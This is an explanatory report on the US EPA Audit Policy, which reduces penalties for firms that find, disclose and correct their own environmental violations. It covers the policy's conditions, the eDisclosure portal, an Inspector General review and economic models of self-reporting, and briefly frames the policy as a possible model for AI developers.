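# The EPA Audit Policy: reduced penalties for firms that find and disclose their own violations, and its use as a model for AI developers

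## Why firms hesitate to audit themselves, and how EPA responded

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the country's main pollution laws, issued the Audit Policy in December 1995 and revised it in April 2000. EPA wanted firms to look for violations that its own inspectors might never find. Under the policy, a firm that finds its own violation, reports it promptly to EPA and corrects it can avoid all or most of the punitive part of the fine, and EPA will generally not recommend that prosecutors charge the firm with a crime.

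### How EPA fines a firm

EPA learns of violations from its inspectors, from data that firms must submit by law, and from others such as employees, neighbours and environmental groups. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995) acknowledged that government resources were limited and that the fullest compliance would depend on firms policing themselves. State agencies, which run many federal programmes on EPA's behalf, also had limited resources. *Pollution Absolution*, a 1994 article in the Denver weekly *Westword*, quoted a lawyer who had drafted a Colorado bill to protect self-audits. She said of the state's backlogged health department, "It would be impossible for them to find everyone."

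When EPA does act, it usually handles the case itself, through its quasi-judicial administrative system. Civil judicial cases go to the Department of Justice and then to a court, where the remedies may be harsher but EPA has less control over the outcome (Pfaff and Sanchirico 2004, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*). In 1994, EPA took nearly 3,600 administrative actions and made 430 civil referrals to the Justice Department and 220 criminal referrals (Banks 1996, *EPA's New Enforcement Policy*). Civil penalties came to almost $114 million, about three times the criminal fines, and state agencies brought another 11,334 civil cases. Since most violators face civil penalties, a discount on those penalties reaches far more firms than a promise about prosecution.

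The bill has two parts. Under a framework that EPA adopted in 1984, its staff begin with a sum:

preliminary penalty = economic benefit + gravity-based penalty

They then adjust the total for factors such as wilfulness and cooperation. The economic benefit is whatever the firm gained or saved by not complying, such as the return on money it should have spent on a filter two years earlier. EPA gives two reasons for taking this back. Taxpayers who pay late expect to owe interest, and a firm that delays spending on compliance should not be able to undercut competitors who paid on time. The gravity-based penalty is added as punishment and reflects how serious the violation was. Without it, a firm would be no worse off for having broken the law, even if EPA caught it every time.

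Before 1995, a firm could not count on much credit for finding its own violations. Several statutes required EPA to consider a violator's "good faith efforts to comply", but the agency's penalty rules allowed only a vague and modest adjustment for them. Banks found that under the 1990 rules for hazardous waste, even exemplary efforts would ordinarily reduce the gravity-based part of a penalty by no more than 25 percent.

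### The self-audit dilemma

A large firm often cannot know whether it complies with the law unless it checks. To comply at its Texas facilities, Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks, which produced between four and seven million pieces of data to organise and interpret. Pfaff and Sanchirico use this example to show why a self-audit, a firm's own systematic check of whether it obeys the law, can be a practical necessity. However, GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, observed in the mid-1990s that no law required environmental auditing. Many firms had violations to find. *Moving Beyond the Body Count and Toward Compliance* (1995), a note in the *Vermont Law Review*, cites a survey of more than 200 corporate general counsel in which two-thirds admitted that their business had broken state or federal rules in the preceding year, and only 30 percent believed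 that full compliance with environmental regulation was possible.

An audit leaves a record, and Pfaff and Sanchirico list the ways it can reach people outside the firm. A disgruntled employee may go to the regulator, or a loyal one may be subpoenaed to testify under oath. Opponents in a lawsuit may obtain the documents and computer files, or someone may send copies to EPA anonymously. State prosecutors can also use an audit report, as can environmental groups suing under the pollution statutes and neighbours claiming for damaged land or health. Auditing therefore raises the detection probability, the chance that the regulator will learn of a violation. A firm can keep that chance lower by not auditing, but then the pollution continues.

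Firms also face the cost of correcting the violations they find, which reduced penalties do not remove. At a public meeting EPA held in 1994, Carl Mattia described twelve years at a small corporation that was reluctant to audit. Its lawyers warned of liability, and an audit would have been expensive. The company also knew that it would have to correct whatever an audit found, and was not sure it had the money.

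It is harder to say how much the fear of exposure held firms back, because both sides drew on the same evidence. In 1995 the accounting firm Price Waterhouse surveyed companies about their auditing. EPA concluded from the results that the few large and mid-sized companies that did not audit mostly saw no need to, and that confidentiality was among their least important reasons. Reason's *Tastes Great! More Polluting!*, a magazine article in favour of legal protection, reported from the same survey that more than 45 percent of the companies that did audit were unwilling to expand their programmes because the information could be used against them. Both readings can be true, since fear seldom stopped a large company from auditing but may well have kept many audits narrower. The survey answers probably overstate the fear somewhat, because companies hoping for legal relief had good reason to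 report it. Actual harm was also rare. EPA reviewed its criminal docket and found no prosecution for a violation that a firm had discovered in an audit and disclosed.

### The Coors case

The firms did have one strong example, the Coors Brewing Company in Colorado. Brewers and regulators had long assumed that making beer released hardly any volatile organic compounds, a class of air pollutant. A 1985 EPA document called emissions from fermentation negligible, and a 1983 California study estimated that producing 20.7 million barrels of beer released about 42 tons. Coors suspected that the official figures were too low and paid for its own study, which was completed in 1992. Volokh's *Carrots over sticks* reports that the study took 18 months, cost $1.5 million and found that Coors was releasing 650 to 750 tons a year from roughly the same volume of beer. Much of this came from beer spilled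 during production, packaging and disposal. The *Vermont Law Review* note gives a cost of $1 million and emissions of nearly 850 tons. Both accounts put emissions at more than fifteen times the California estimate.

Coors took the results to the Colorado Department of Health. On July 22, 1993, the department fined Coors $1.05 million, the largest air pollution penalty the department had ever imposed, with a payment for economic benefit to follow. Of the 189 violations listed in the order, only 33 concerned the emissions themselves. Another 100 were failures to file emission notices and 56 were permit violations, many for sources that, as Volokh points out, neither Coors nor the department had known about before the study.

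In February 1994 the two sides settled for $237,000. Coors paid a $100,000 fine and $137,000 for economic benefit, gave up 70 tons of pollution allowances and accepted a two-year schedule for bringing all its sources into compliance. A discount like the one EPA later offered would have reduced only the $100,000 fine.

Industry groups across the country held the case up as proof that firms were punished for honesty. Retellings tend to omit the health department's response. It said it had suspected the excess emissions for years and had issued the brewery's permits for 1990 and 1991 on the understanding that Coors would study the emissions comprehensively. Coors also had a legal duty to analyse and disclose its emissions, so on this view it had only handed over what it already owed. The *Vermont Law Review* note replies that this hardly matters, because firms decide whether to audit based on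 what they believe regulators will do. That is a fair explanation of why the case frightened people, but a weaker reason for making law. Westword also reported that Colorado's main business association had been lobbying for legal protection since 1989, four years before Coors was fined.

### From the 1986 statement to the revision of 2000

EPA recognized early that firms hesitated to audit themselves, but at first it offered them little. Its *Environmental Auditing Policy Statement* (1986) urged firms to audit, defining an audit as a "systematic, documented, periodic and objective review" of how well their operations met environmental requirements. EPA promised not to request audit reports routinely, because it thought routine requests would lead to fewer and worse audits. But it kept the right to demand a report when it needed one, and it declined to offer lighter enforcement in return for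 auditing, an exchange it thought "fraught with legal and policy obstacles". Staff could take a firm's honest efforts into account case by case, but companies that had asked for protection from compliance "witch hunts" got no specified penalty reduction they could budget for.

States then began passing laws that kept audit reports confidential, barred penalties for disclosed violations, or did both. Four had done so by early 1994, and fourteen by the end of 1995. EPA was alarmed, according to Banks. In May 1994 its administrator, Carol Browner, ordered a review of whether firms needed further incentives, and the public meeting that July drew more people from industry than a Washington hotel ballroom could hold.

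The first product of that review was EPA's *Voluntary Environmental Self-Policing and Self-Disclosure Interim Policy Statement* (1995), published on April 3. In it, the agency specified for the first time how much it would reduce penalties. It would waive the whole gravity-based penalty for firms that met seven conditions, and up to 75 percent of it for firms that met most of them. EPA received more than 300 responses. The final policy of December 22, 1995 fixed the partial reduction at 75 percent and reserved the full waiver for systematic discovery, meaning that the firm had found the violation through an audit or an organised system for managing compliance. It set nine conditions, including a 10-day deadline for telling EPA in writing. Under both policies, EPA could still recover the economic benefit a firm had gained from the violation, though it may waive a trivial amount.

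EPA revised the policy on April 11, 2000, after reviewing its first years. *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) lengthened the disclosure period from 10 days to 21 and clarified the terms for companies with many facilities and for new owners of existing facilities. EPA described the changes as fine-tuning. By then, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and 88 percent of the users who answered a survey said they would use the policy again. The survey covered only firms that had chosen to disclose, so it does not show what other firms thought of the policy.

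In every version, the Audit Policy has been guidance on how EPA uses its discretion, rather than a statute or regulation. It applies only to settlements and cannot be used in pleadings or at trial. It gives firms no right that a court would enforce, and EPA may depart from it on the facts of a case or rewrite it without public notice. Many companies asked for a binding rule, but EPA answered in 2000 that the policy was working and that guidance is much easier to amend. The Justice Department makes its own decisions about prosecution, and private groups can still sue. Firms do have some basis for predicting how EPA will treat them, because EPA tells its staff to follow the policy and publishes its settlement agreements, which show how it has treated earlier disclosers.

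EPA's discretion also affects the value of the discounts, which depends on the fine a firm would otherwise expect. EPA itself argued in 1986 that credible enforcement gives firms a strong reason to audit. It still lists the same two discounts and now takes most disclosures through an online portal. But *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) describes an agency retreating from its role of protecting clean air and water. If firms come to expect fewer fines, the discounts will lose value even if the policy's text stays the same.

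### Self-policing and mandatory reporting

Much of what EPA knows about a factory comes from mandatory reporting. By law, many plants must run continuous monitors on their smokestacks or sample their wastewater, and report the results. Firms must also immediately report certain spills. A firm polices itself when it finds, discloses and corrects a violation that no rule required it to look for. EPA does not reduce the penalty when a required monitor shows a reading over the limit, because the firm would have had to produce that reading anyway.

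A violation can qualify for reduced penalties if the firm discovered it voluntarily, even if the law required the firm to report it. For example, a firm might choose to conduct an audit and find a chemical release that it should have reported to EPA. The interim policy had required the disclosure itself to be voluntary, but EPA dropped that requirement after commenters pointed out that the law already required so much reporting that few disclosures would qualify. A firm must still meet any shorter deadline that the law sets for its report, and EPA said that it did not mean the policy to excuse late reports. Under these terms, EPA could have argued that Coors's discovery was not voluntary if the company's permits really did rest on an understanding that it would study its emissions.

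### Three views of the bargain

EPA holds that relief from the punitive part of the fine is enough. It rewards firms for coming forward, lets the government still recover what they gained by violating the rules, and keeps information about pollution public. Many companies and state legislators have called this too little, because a firm that discloses still depends on the agency's goodwill, and others can still use its audit against it. They want audit privilege, which keeps the documents out of court and away from regulators, and audit immunity, which bars the penalty outright. Pfaff and Sanchirico raise a different doubt, that firms mostly disclose minor violations, so the government gives relief for trivial disclosures and learns little about serious pollution. The same disagreement applies to whether a similar offer would lead developers of the most capable AI models to audit themselves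 and report their safety lapses.

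## What a firm must do to have its penalty reduced

A firm must meet all nine of EPA's conditions to have the gravity-based penalty waived in full, and all but systematic discovery to have it reduced by 75 percent. EPA has not changed the conditions since its 2000 policy. Many of them depend on details that EPA (2021) explained in its answers to frequently asked questions.

### Finding the violation

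The first condition is systematic discovery of the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system. EPA reserves the full waiver for firms that search this way because it believes audits and management systems prevent future violations as well as expose current ones. Firms need not tell EPA before they start an audit, and they can take as long as they like to complete it.

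A firm that relies on a management system must also document its compliance procedures, who is responsible for them at each facility, and how it monitors whether staff follow them. It needs a way for employees to report violations without fear of retaliation, suitable incentives and discipline, and a procedure for correcting what it finds. EPA adapted these criteria from existing codes, including the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations. It may require the firm to make a description of its system public.

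Firms also find violations by chance, for example when an engineer planning a new boiler notices that the old one never had a permit. EPA offers the smaller reduction because it wants firms to disclose these violations too, and it expects some of them to set up an audit programme later. A separate policy allows businesses with 100 or fewer employees to get the full waiver without a systematic audit.

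Discovery must also be voluntary. A violation does not qualify if the firm found it through monitoring, sampling or auditing that a law, permit, order or settlement required. A violation can still qualify if the law requires the firm to report it once found.

It is harder to decide whether a discovery was voluntary where the legal duty to check is broad. Under Title V of the Clean Air Act, a plant applying for an operating permit must inquire into its compliance with every applicable requirement, and once it holds the permit it must certify its compliance at least once a year. EPA therefore generally treats violations that a plant finds during this work as involuntary discoveries. It may make an exception if the plant disclosed the violation well before its permit application and for unrelated reasons, or if the regulator mistakenly left a requirement out of the permit, because the yearly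 certification covers only the permit's terms. Firms that must check themselves more thoroughly by law can therefore get reduced penalties for fewer of their violations.

EPA also excludes violations found in an audit that a settlement required, unless the audit is part of a comprehensive environmental management system that the firm agreed to adopt. EPA feared that firms would be less willing to agree to such systems without this exception.

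### Disclosing within 21 days

The firm must disclose the violation in writing within 21 calendar days of discovering it, or sooner if another law sets a shorter deadline. EPA wants time to respond if the violation is dangerous, and it takes prompt disclosure as a sign of good faith. The public also relies on timely reports to judge health risks.

The 21-day disclosure period begins once anyone who runs the facility, works there or acts as its agent has an "objectively reasonable basis" for thinking that the firm may have broken the law. The test is what a prudent person with the same information would have believed, so the period can begin even if the employee didn't notice the problem. Contractors who work on site may count as employees or agents. If a technician learns on March 1 that a storage tank lacks a permit but does not tell the environmental manager until March 20, the firm must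 still disclose by March 22, two days later.

Each violation has its own 21-day disclosure deadline, so a firm conducting a long audit cannot save everything for the final report. It also cannot wait until it is certain that it broke the law. It can tell EPA that it "may have" done so without admitting that it did, and EPA recommends that firms in doubt disclose and let regulators decide. If the firm runs the same equipment in the same way at other sites, it should disclose the likely violations there at the same time. If the other sites differ, or the firm does not know whether they do, it can audit them before disclosing.

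A firm that wants to settle a federal claim must disclose the violation to EPA, even if it has already told the state. Some states have audit programmes much like EPA's, and EPA has signed agreements with some of these states under which each agency generally intends to defer to the other's decision. EPA notes that some firms may find this assurance enough and disclose only to the state.

### Disclosing before anyone else does

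EPA also requires the firm to discover and disclose the violation independently, before the government would probably have learned of it by other means. The firm is too late if an agency has already begun an inspection or investigation or requested information. It is also too late if a citizens' group has given notice that it will sue, or if a third party has complained. An informal letter to EPA from a neighbourhood group counts as a complaint. EPA wants firms to take the initiative instead of waiting for signs that enforcement is coming.

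A firm also fails the independence condition, and can lose its chance of a reduced penalty, if an employee reports the violation to the government first. A single employee's knowledge of a violation can start the firm's 21-day disclosure period. A firm that hopes to use the policy therefore has a strong reason to make sure staff bring problems to management quickly.

If EPA inspectors find a violation during a firm's own audit, before the firm does, the firm ordinarily gets no credit for it. EPA may still reduce the penalty if the firm disclosed a violation in good faith without knowing that a civil investigation had begun. An investigation at one plant does not automatically disqualify the firm's disclosures about its other plants. A firm can also qualify if EPA staff suggested the audit, unless EPA was already investigating the sites or about to find the violations.

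### Correcting the violation and preventing another

The firm has 60 days to correct the violation, certify in writing that it has done so, and remedy any harm. These 60 days also run from discovery, so a firm that takes the full 21 days to disclose has 39 left for the repair. EPA can require faster action to protect health or the environment. It can also allow more time, for example when the firm must buy equipment, if the firm asks before the 60 days end. For complex repairs, EPA may require a public written agreement or a court decree so that it can enforce the firm's commitments.

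Some violations cannot be corrected, such as a missed deadline or a shipment of hazardous waste that left the firm's control without the required tracking document. EPA may still reduce the penalty if the firm takes steps to prevent a recurrence and does whatever it still can, such as completing the overdue task.

Every firm must agree in writing to take steps to prevent the violation from happening again. EPA leaves the choice of steps fairly open, but suggests improving auditing or management systems. It counts this condition among the policy's safeguards, since a firm that fixed a leak but not the poor maintenance that caused it would soon have another violation and seek another penalty reduction.

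### Repeat violations, serious harm and cooperation

A firm gets no relief if the same or a closely related violation occurred at the same facility within the past three years. It also gets none if the violation was part of a pattern across its facilities within the past five years. EPA does not want to waive penalties for firms that knew about a problem and let it recur. It chose fixed periods so that firms could tell in advance whether they would qualify.

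The periods start on the date the government notified the firm of the earlier violation. EPA gives the example of a firm that failed to file a report on January 1, 2020, received a notice of violation on June 1 and settled on December 1. Its three years began on June 1. An earlier violation counts even if the firm received a penalty reduction for it, so a firm cannot expect a reduction each time it repeats and discloses the same violation.

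The rule on patterns could disqualify large companies, which often make the same mistake at many sites. EPA softens it by treating everything a firm finds in one audit effort and discloses together as a single disclosure, even if it covers hundreds of violations. Between 1995 and 2020, EPA found a disqualifying company-wide pattern in less than one percent of cases.

EPA also excludes violations that caused serious actual harm or may have presented an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. Releasing a pollutant does not by itself disqualify a firm, because many releases cause no such harm or danger. EPA also excludes breaches of an order or consent agreement, since firms would have little reason to comply with their settlements if breaking them carried no penalty.

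EPA has rarely used the exclusion for serious harm or endangerment. It had refused no disclosures on that ground by the 2000 revision. Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and EPA refused relief for this reason fewer than a dozen times. One refusal involved a release that forced the surrounding community to evacuate, and another involved an employee's death.

Finally, the firm must cooperate with EPA. It must provide the information the agency needs to decide whether the policy applies, and must not hide, destroy or tamper with evidence.

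### Prosecution and audit reports

EPA generally promises not to recommend criminal charges against a firm that discloses its violations, even if the firm did not discover them systematically. The firm must meet the other eight conditions, have acted in good faith, and adopt a systematic approach to preventing a recurrence. EPA withholds the promise if senior managers took part in the violation or deliberately ignored it, or if the firm's management commonly concealed or condoned violations. The promise covers only the firm, so EPA may still recommend charges against individual managers and employees.

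A Voluntary Disclosure Board, which EPA set up in 1997, considers disclosures of possible crimes. It advises the head of EPA's criminal enforcement office, who makes a recommendation to federal prosecutors. The prosecutors can reject the recommendation.

EPA also stands by its 1986 promise about audit reports and adds that it will not use one to start an investigation. EPA defines the report as the auditors' documented analysis, conclusions and recommendations, so neither commitment covers the data they collected. If EPA has independent reason to suspect a violation, it may seek any relevant information. It may also ask for a report when it cannot otherwise tell whether a firm meets the conditions, though it says this is rare. A firm that discloses a possible crime must hand over the part of the report that revealed the violation and give EPA access to the people who conducted the audit.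 EPA opposes state laws that would make audit reports privileged.

### What the discount is worth

Suppose a factory ran for two years without a required pollution control. EPA sets the gravity-based penalty at $200,000 and calculates that the factory gained $30,000 by delaying the expense.

| How EPA treats the violation | Gravity-based penalty | Economic benefit | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No credit | $200,000 | $30,000 | $230,000 |
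| 75% reduction, without systematic discovery | $50,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| 100% reduction, with systematic discovery | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The factory saves $150,000 by disclosing this violation, even if it found the problem by chance. It saves another $50,000 if it found the problem through an audit or management system.

The $30,000 stays in every row because the discounts apply only to the punitive part of the fine. If EPA waived this sum too, the factory would come out $30,000 ahead of a rival that had obeyed the law from the start. Many of EPA's penalty policies for particular statutes set a minimum below which staff do not routinely collect the economic benefit, although EPA may still collect it where a waiver would clearly put a law-abiding competitor at a disadvantage. A firm that filed a form late may have gained almost nothing by the delay, so its penalty can fall to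 zero. EPA also forgives part of the economic benefit for new owners of a facility, under separate terms.

The discount reduces the total penalty much less for a firm that saved a lot of money by not complying. If the two amounts were reversed, with a gravity-based penalty of $30,000 and an economic benefit of $200,000, the full waiver would reduce the total from $230,000 to $200,000, or by 13 percent, compared with 87 percent in the original example.

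A firm that qualifies for a 75 percent reduction may negotiate a further reduction if it corrects the violation faster or more extensively than the policy requires. If a firm misses a condition, EPA applies its ordinary penalty rules, which may still give some credit for good faith, even where the violation caused serious harm.

### The eDisclosure portal

Until 2015, EPA staff dealt directly with each firm or its lawyers. In its *Notice of eDisclosure Portal Launch* (2015), EPA acknowledged that the number of disclosures had made it harder to resolve them promptly. On December 9 that year it opened eDisclosure, an online portal that processes disclosures automatically. Firms must now use it for civil violations, although new owners who want their special terms still deal with EPA staff. EPA (2021) reported between 499 and 622 submissions a year from fiscal 2016 to 2020.

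A firm first registers, then describes the possible violation within 21 days of discovering it. It has 60 days from that submission to certify that it has corrected the violation and met the policy's conditions. The portal then sorts the disclosure into one of two categories.

Category 1 covers most violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), which requires firms to report hazardous chemicals they hold or release. It excludes failures to report a chemical release and violations that brought the firm a significant economic benefit. The firm must meet all nine conditions, or those of the small business policy. The portal then immediately issues an electronic Notice of Determination, confirming that the matter is resolved without a civil penalty as long as the firm's account is accurate and complete. EPA spot-checks these disclosures afterwards. It limited automatic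 resolution to EPCRA because about half of all disclosures concerned that law, staff had long experience with them, and compliance was easy to confirm.

Category 2 covers everything else, including every violation of the air, water and hazardous waste laws and any EPCRA violation that the firm did not discover systematically. For these, the portal issues only an Acknowledgement Letter. In it, EPA confirms receipt of the disclosure and promises that, if it ever considers enforcement, it will decide whether the firm qualifies for a reduced penalty. EPA concedes that this leaves the matter less settled for the firm, but argues that the letter is still a valuable receipt that may show good faith.

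About 45 percent of the violations that firms disclosed through the portal in its first five years fell under laws other than EPCRA, so they could not be resolved automatically. A firm that discloses a missing emissions permit, for example, must correct the violation and certify that it has done so, and may never hear whether it earned the discount. If EPA never pursues the firm, there is no penalty to reduce, but the firm cannot be sure of that when it decides whether to disclose, and the letter does not prevent EPA from pursuing it later.

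The two categories also differ in how much time they allow for correcting a violation. A firm in Category 1 that asks for more time moves to Category 2. In Category 2, a firm can take an extra 30 days without explanation. It can request more, up to 180 days after discovery, but EPA may later decide that the correction was not prompt. The 21-day limit for disclosure is stricter. Under the 2000 policy, staff could accept a late disclosure in exceptional cases, but the portal now responds to one automatically with an Ineligibility Letter. The firm can upload an explanation for EPA to consider if the agency later brings a case.

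Before the portal, EPA generally withheld disclosures from members of the public who requested them until it had resolved the cases. With the portal, it said it expected to release disclosures in both categories fairly soon after receiving them. It argued that firms whose violations were wholly in the past faced little risk of a citizen suit, which is less reassuring for a firm that is still correcting its violation.

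### The Inspector General's criticism

EPA does not rule on most Category 2 disclosures when they arrive, so it relies on screening to find the dangerous ones. In 2015 it committed to checking them for "significant concerns such as criminal conduct and potential imminent hazards". On June 30, 2022, EPA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, reported in *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure of Environmental Violations* that EPA could not ensure that its screening was effective, and that concerns it missed could threaten health and the environment.

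Thompson Hine's *Where Have All My Disclosed Violations Gone* (2022), a law firm's account of the findings, reports that half of EPA's ten regional offices were not screening Category 2 disclosures at all. Region 5, which covers much of the Midwest, had no staff assigned to the task and no access to the portal. EPA headquarters considered screening the regions' responsibility.

The Inspector General accepted that serious cases were rare but found some that needed closer attention. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Increases Scrutiny of Self-Reporting Through the eDisclosure System* describes a disclosed hazardous release that had forced the surrounding community to evacuate. Such a violation would probably not qualify for a reduced penalty. Other significant concerns included continuing discharges, improper waste storage and the continued sale of an unregistered pesticide.

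EPA agreed to all four of the Inspector General's recommendations. It committed to train headquarters and regional staff by September 30, 2022. By September 30, 2023, it was to issue national guidance on screening, adopt measures of the system's performance, and work with the regions to improve the portal.

These findings make EPA's low count of refusals, fewer than a dozen in 25 years, weak evidence that nearly all disclosures met the condition, at least after 2015. For the last five of those 25 years, EPA decided whether a Category 2 disclosure qualified only if it was considering enforcement, and half its regions were not looking for serious violations among the disclosures. The count could be low because firms seldom disclose violations that caused serious harm or because EPA missed some.

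### Changes in 2025 and 2026

EPA has recently changed its approach to enforcement but not the nine conditions or the discounts. Its 2021 answers are still the current guidance. In August 2025, *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* (D'Angelo and Green, 2025) reported that the agency appeared to favour voluntary disclosure and help with compliance over adversarial enforcement. On December 5, Craig Pritzlaff, then acting head of EPA's enforcement office, made that preference explicit in an internal memorandum. *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* (Fish and Walkley, 2026) summarises it as putting compliance ahead of prolonged negotiation or aggressive enforcement. *Aligning With EPA's 'Compliance First' Enforcement Policy* (Geis and Patel, 2026) adds that staff are to rely less on formal enforcement and expansive legal theories.

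*EPA's Compliance First Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities*, from the law firm Butler Snow, advises firms in Tennessee to use the Audit Policy while EPA keeps to its present approach. That advice is soundest for Category 1 disclosures, where the firm learns at once whether it qualifies. In Category 2, the firm gets an Acknowledgement Letter now, but EPA decides whether it qualifies later, possibly under an administration with a different view of enforcement.

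## The economic case for charging disclosers less

A firm that stays silent about a violation pays a large fine if the regulator finds out and nothing otherwise, while a firm that discloses pays a smaller fine for certain. Economists have asked how small that fine must be to persuade firms to disclose, and whether offering it makes them less careful to avoid violations.

### A certain fine in place of a risky one

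Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a regulator can charge disclosers less without encouraging violations. Suppose a regulator inspects one firm in five and fines every violator it finds $100,000. A violator that keeps quiet will pay $20,000 on average. Now the regulator offers to charge any firm that admits a violation $20,000 and not inspect it. A firm that cares only about its average costs loses nothing by accepting. A violation still costs $20,000 on average, so such a firm still breaks the law only if it would gain more than that.

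The regulator has less work, however. Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms violate the law. Without the offer, the regulator inspects 200 firms, finds about 60 violators and collects $6 million. With the offer, all 300 violators come forward and pay the same $6 million in total, and the regulator inspects one in five of the remaining 700 firms, or 140. It must keep inspecting them because the violators came forward only to avoid the risk of inspection.

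A firm that dislikes risk would pay somewhat more than $20,000 to escape a one-in-five chance of losing $100,000. The most it would pay is called its certainty equivalent. If the regulator charges that amount, deterrence stays the same and the firm no longer bears the risk.

The discount must be larger when detection is less likely. If the probability of detection is one in five, a discloser should pay a fifth of the fine, an 80 percent discount. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small to bring violators forward. The factory in the earlier example would owe $230,000 if EPA caught it, $80,000 if it disclosed a chance discovery, and $30,000 if it disclosed a systematic one. Leaving aside the cost of repairs, the factory gains by disclosing a chance discovery only if it thinks the probability of being caught is above about 35 percent, or about 13 percent for a systematic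 discovery.

Disclosure also creates work. The regulator must process a case for every discloser, including the four in five it would never have caught. If an inspection costs $5,000, each discloser saves the regulator $1,000 on average, but processing the extra cases outweighs that saving if each one costs more than $1,250. EPA's portal presumably keeps this cost low for routine chemical reporting. In other settings, disclosure saves no enforcement effort. Police officers watching for speeding must stay at the roadside whether or not some drivers confess. Some firms also cannot confess because, as Kaplow and Shavell acknowledged, they do not know they broke the law. A firm may not realise, for example, that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance.

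### Earlier clean-up and less concealment

The economist Robert Innes found further benefits, the first of which is more clean-up (Innes 1999, *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*). Firms that report a violation always clean it up, while firms that keep quiet do so only if the regulator catches them. In the example above, reporting raises the number of clean-ups from 60 to 300. The public gains from this even if the regulator saves nothing on inspections.

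Violators may also spend money on avoiding detection, which benefits nobody else. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, pointed out that a firm planning to disclose has no reason to spend this money. Higher fines normally lead violators to put more effort into hiding. If violators disclose instead, the regulator can raise fines, inspect less and still deter as many violations.

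In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, every violator reports, but that is not always the best outcome. Suppose the regulator has a 50 percent chance of catching one firm and a 10 percent chance of catching another. A $100,000 fine costs them $50,000 and $10,000 on average. The regulator could double the fine to $200,000 and let disclosers pay $50,000. The first firm would then disclose and pay no more than before. The second would stay silent and face an average fine of $20,000, twice what it faced before. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, showed more generally that the best policy can be one where only the violators most likely to be caught report.

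A regulator that uses disclosure to speed up clean-up may want to charge disclosers less than the average fine they would otherwise face, so that more firms come forward. But Stafford (2007) explains in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* that this also makes violations cheaper, and firms may take less care to prevent them.

### When a firm must pay to look

EPA's policy is meant for firms that have to search for their violations. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, set out the choices of such a firm as a decision tree. The firm decides whether to invest in complying with the law, whether to audit, and whether to disclose what it finds. Consider a firm with these figures:

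- F, the full fine, is $100,000.
- s, the probability that the regulator inspects and finds the violation, is 0.2.
- p, the probability of a violation if the firm does not invest in compliance, is 0.5.
- R, the reduced fine for a disclosed violation, is $5,000.
- A, the cost of an audit, is $3,000.

The way to solve the tree is to start with the last decision. A firm that knows of a violation can pay R = $5,000 or risk an expected fine of sF = $20,000, so it discloses. Before auditing, it does not know whether it has a violation. Auditing, and disclosing if necessary, costs on average

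A + pR = $3,000 + 0.5 × $5,000 = $5,500.

Doing neither costs psF = 0.5 × 0.2 × $100,000 = $10,000. The firm therefore audits.

If s falls to 0.04, the expected fine for a known violation is $4,000. That is less than R, so the firm stays silent, and it has no reason to pay for an audit whose results it would not disclose. If s is 0.08, the firm would disclose a violation it already knew about, because disclosing costs $5,000 and the expected fine is $8,000. But it would not pay to search for one, because its expected cost is $5,500 if it audits and $4,000 if it does nothing. In this example, s must exceed 5 percent for a firm to disclose a known violation and 11 percent for it to audit.

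Many facilities may face lower odds than that. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford 2008) reports that in 2005 EPA inspected or evaluated about 21,000 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities it regulated, or 2 percent. State inspectors visit others, and regulators concentrate on the riskier sites, so a large chemical plant has more reason to audit than a 2 percent chance of inspection would give it.

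### Firms that stop complying

A firm must still decide whether to invest in compliance at all. Three firms that differ only in their cost of compliance respond differently to the offer. Their average costs are shown in brackets.

| Cost of complying | Without the offer | With the offer |
|---:|---|---|
| $4,000 | Complies ($4,000) | Complies ($4,000) |
| $8,000 | Complies ($8,000) | Does not comply; audits and discloses ($5,500) |
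| $12,000 | Does not comply; stays silent ($10,000) | Does not comply; audits and discloses ($5,500) |

The $8,000 firm used to obey the law, but under the policy it prefers to risk a violation and disclose it. The policy's benefit is that the $12,000 firm now looks for violations it would have ignored. Stafford concludes that the offer alone cannot increase initial compliance, because it only makes non-compliance cheaper. It can still improve the environment if the violations that firms correct outweigh those they no longer prevent.

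EPA's conditions limit this damage because a firm must correct any violation it discloses, which adds the repair to the cost of disclosure. If the repair costs $6,000, a disclosed violation costs $11,000, and the average cost of auditing and disclosing rises to $8,500. The firm that can comply for $8,000 goes back to complying. The firm that would spend $12,000 to comply still discloses, because a violator that EPA catches must also pay for the repair, which brings the average cost of staying silent to $10,600.

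EPA also recovers the economic benefit, so in Stafford's example a firm gains nothing by skipping its daily sampling on purpose and disclosing later.

This protection is weaker against carelessness. Suppose EPA waives the gravity-based penalty but takes back the $8,000 that the middle firm saved by not complying. Half the time no violation results and the firm keeps the money, so it pays an average of $7,000, made up of $3,000 for the audit and $4,000 in recovered savings. That is less than the $8,000 cost of complying. If repairing a violation cost more than $2,000, carelessness would cost more than compliance. Together, the two conditions answer most of the objection, but less completely where violations are cheap to correct or EPA does not collect a small economic benefit.

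A regulator can also shift inspections from firms that audit and disclose to firms that violate deliberately. It could reduce s from 0.2 to 0.12 for the firms that audit and disclose, and they would still find doing so worthwhile, at $5,500 against $6,000. Stafford found that shifting inspections in this way can raise overall compliance.

### Fining firms for not looking

Stafford's tree leaves out the fact that an audit itself raises the probability of detection, which deters firms from auditing. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) included this effect in *Environmental Self-Auditing* and concluded that the fine should depend on how much effort a firm put into investigating.

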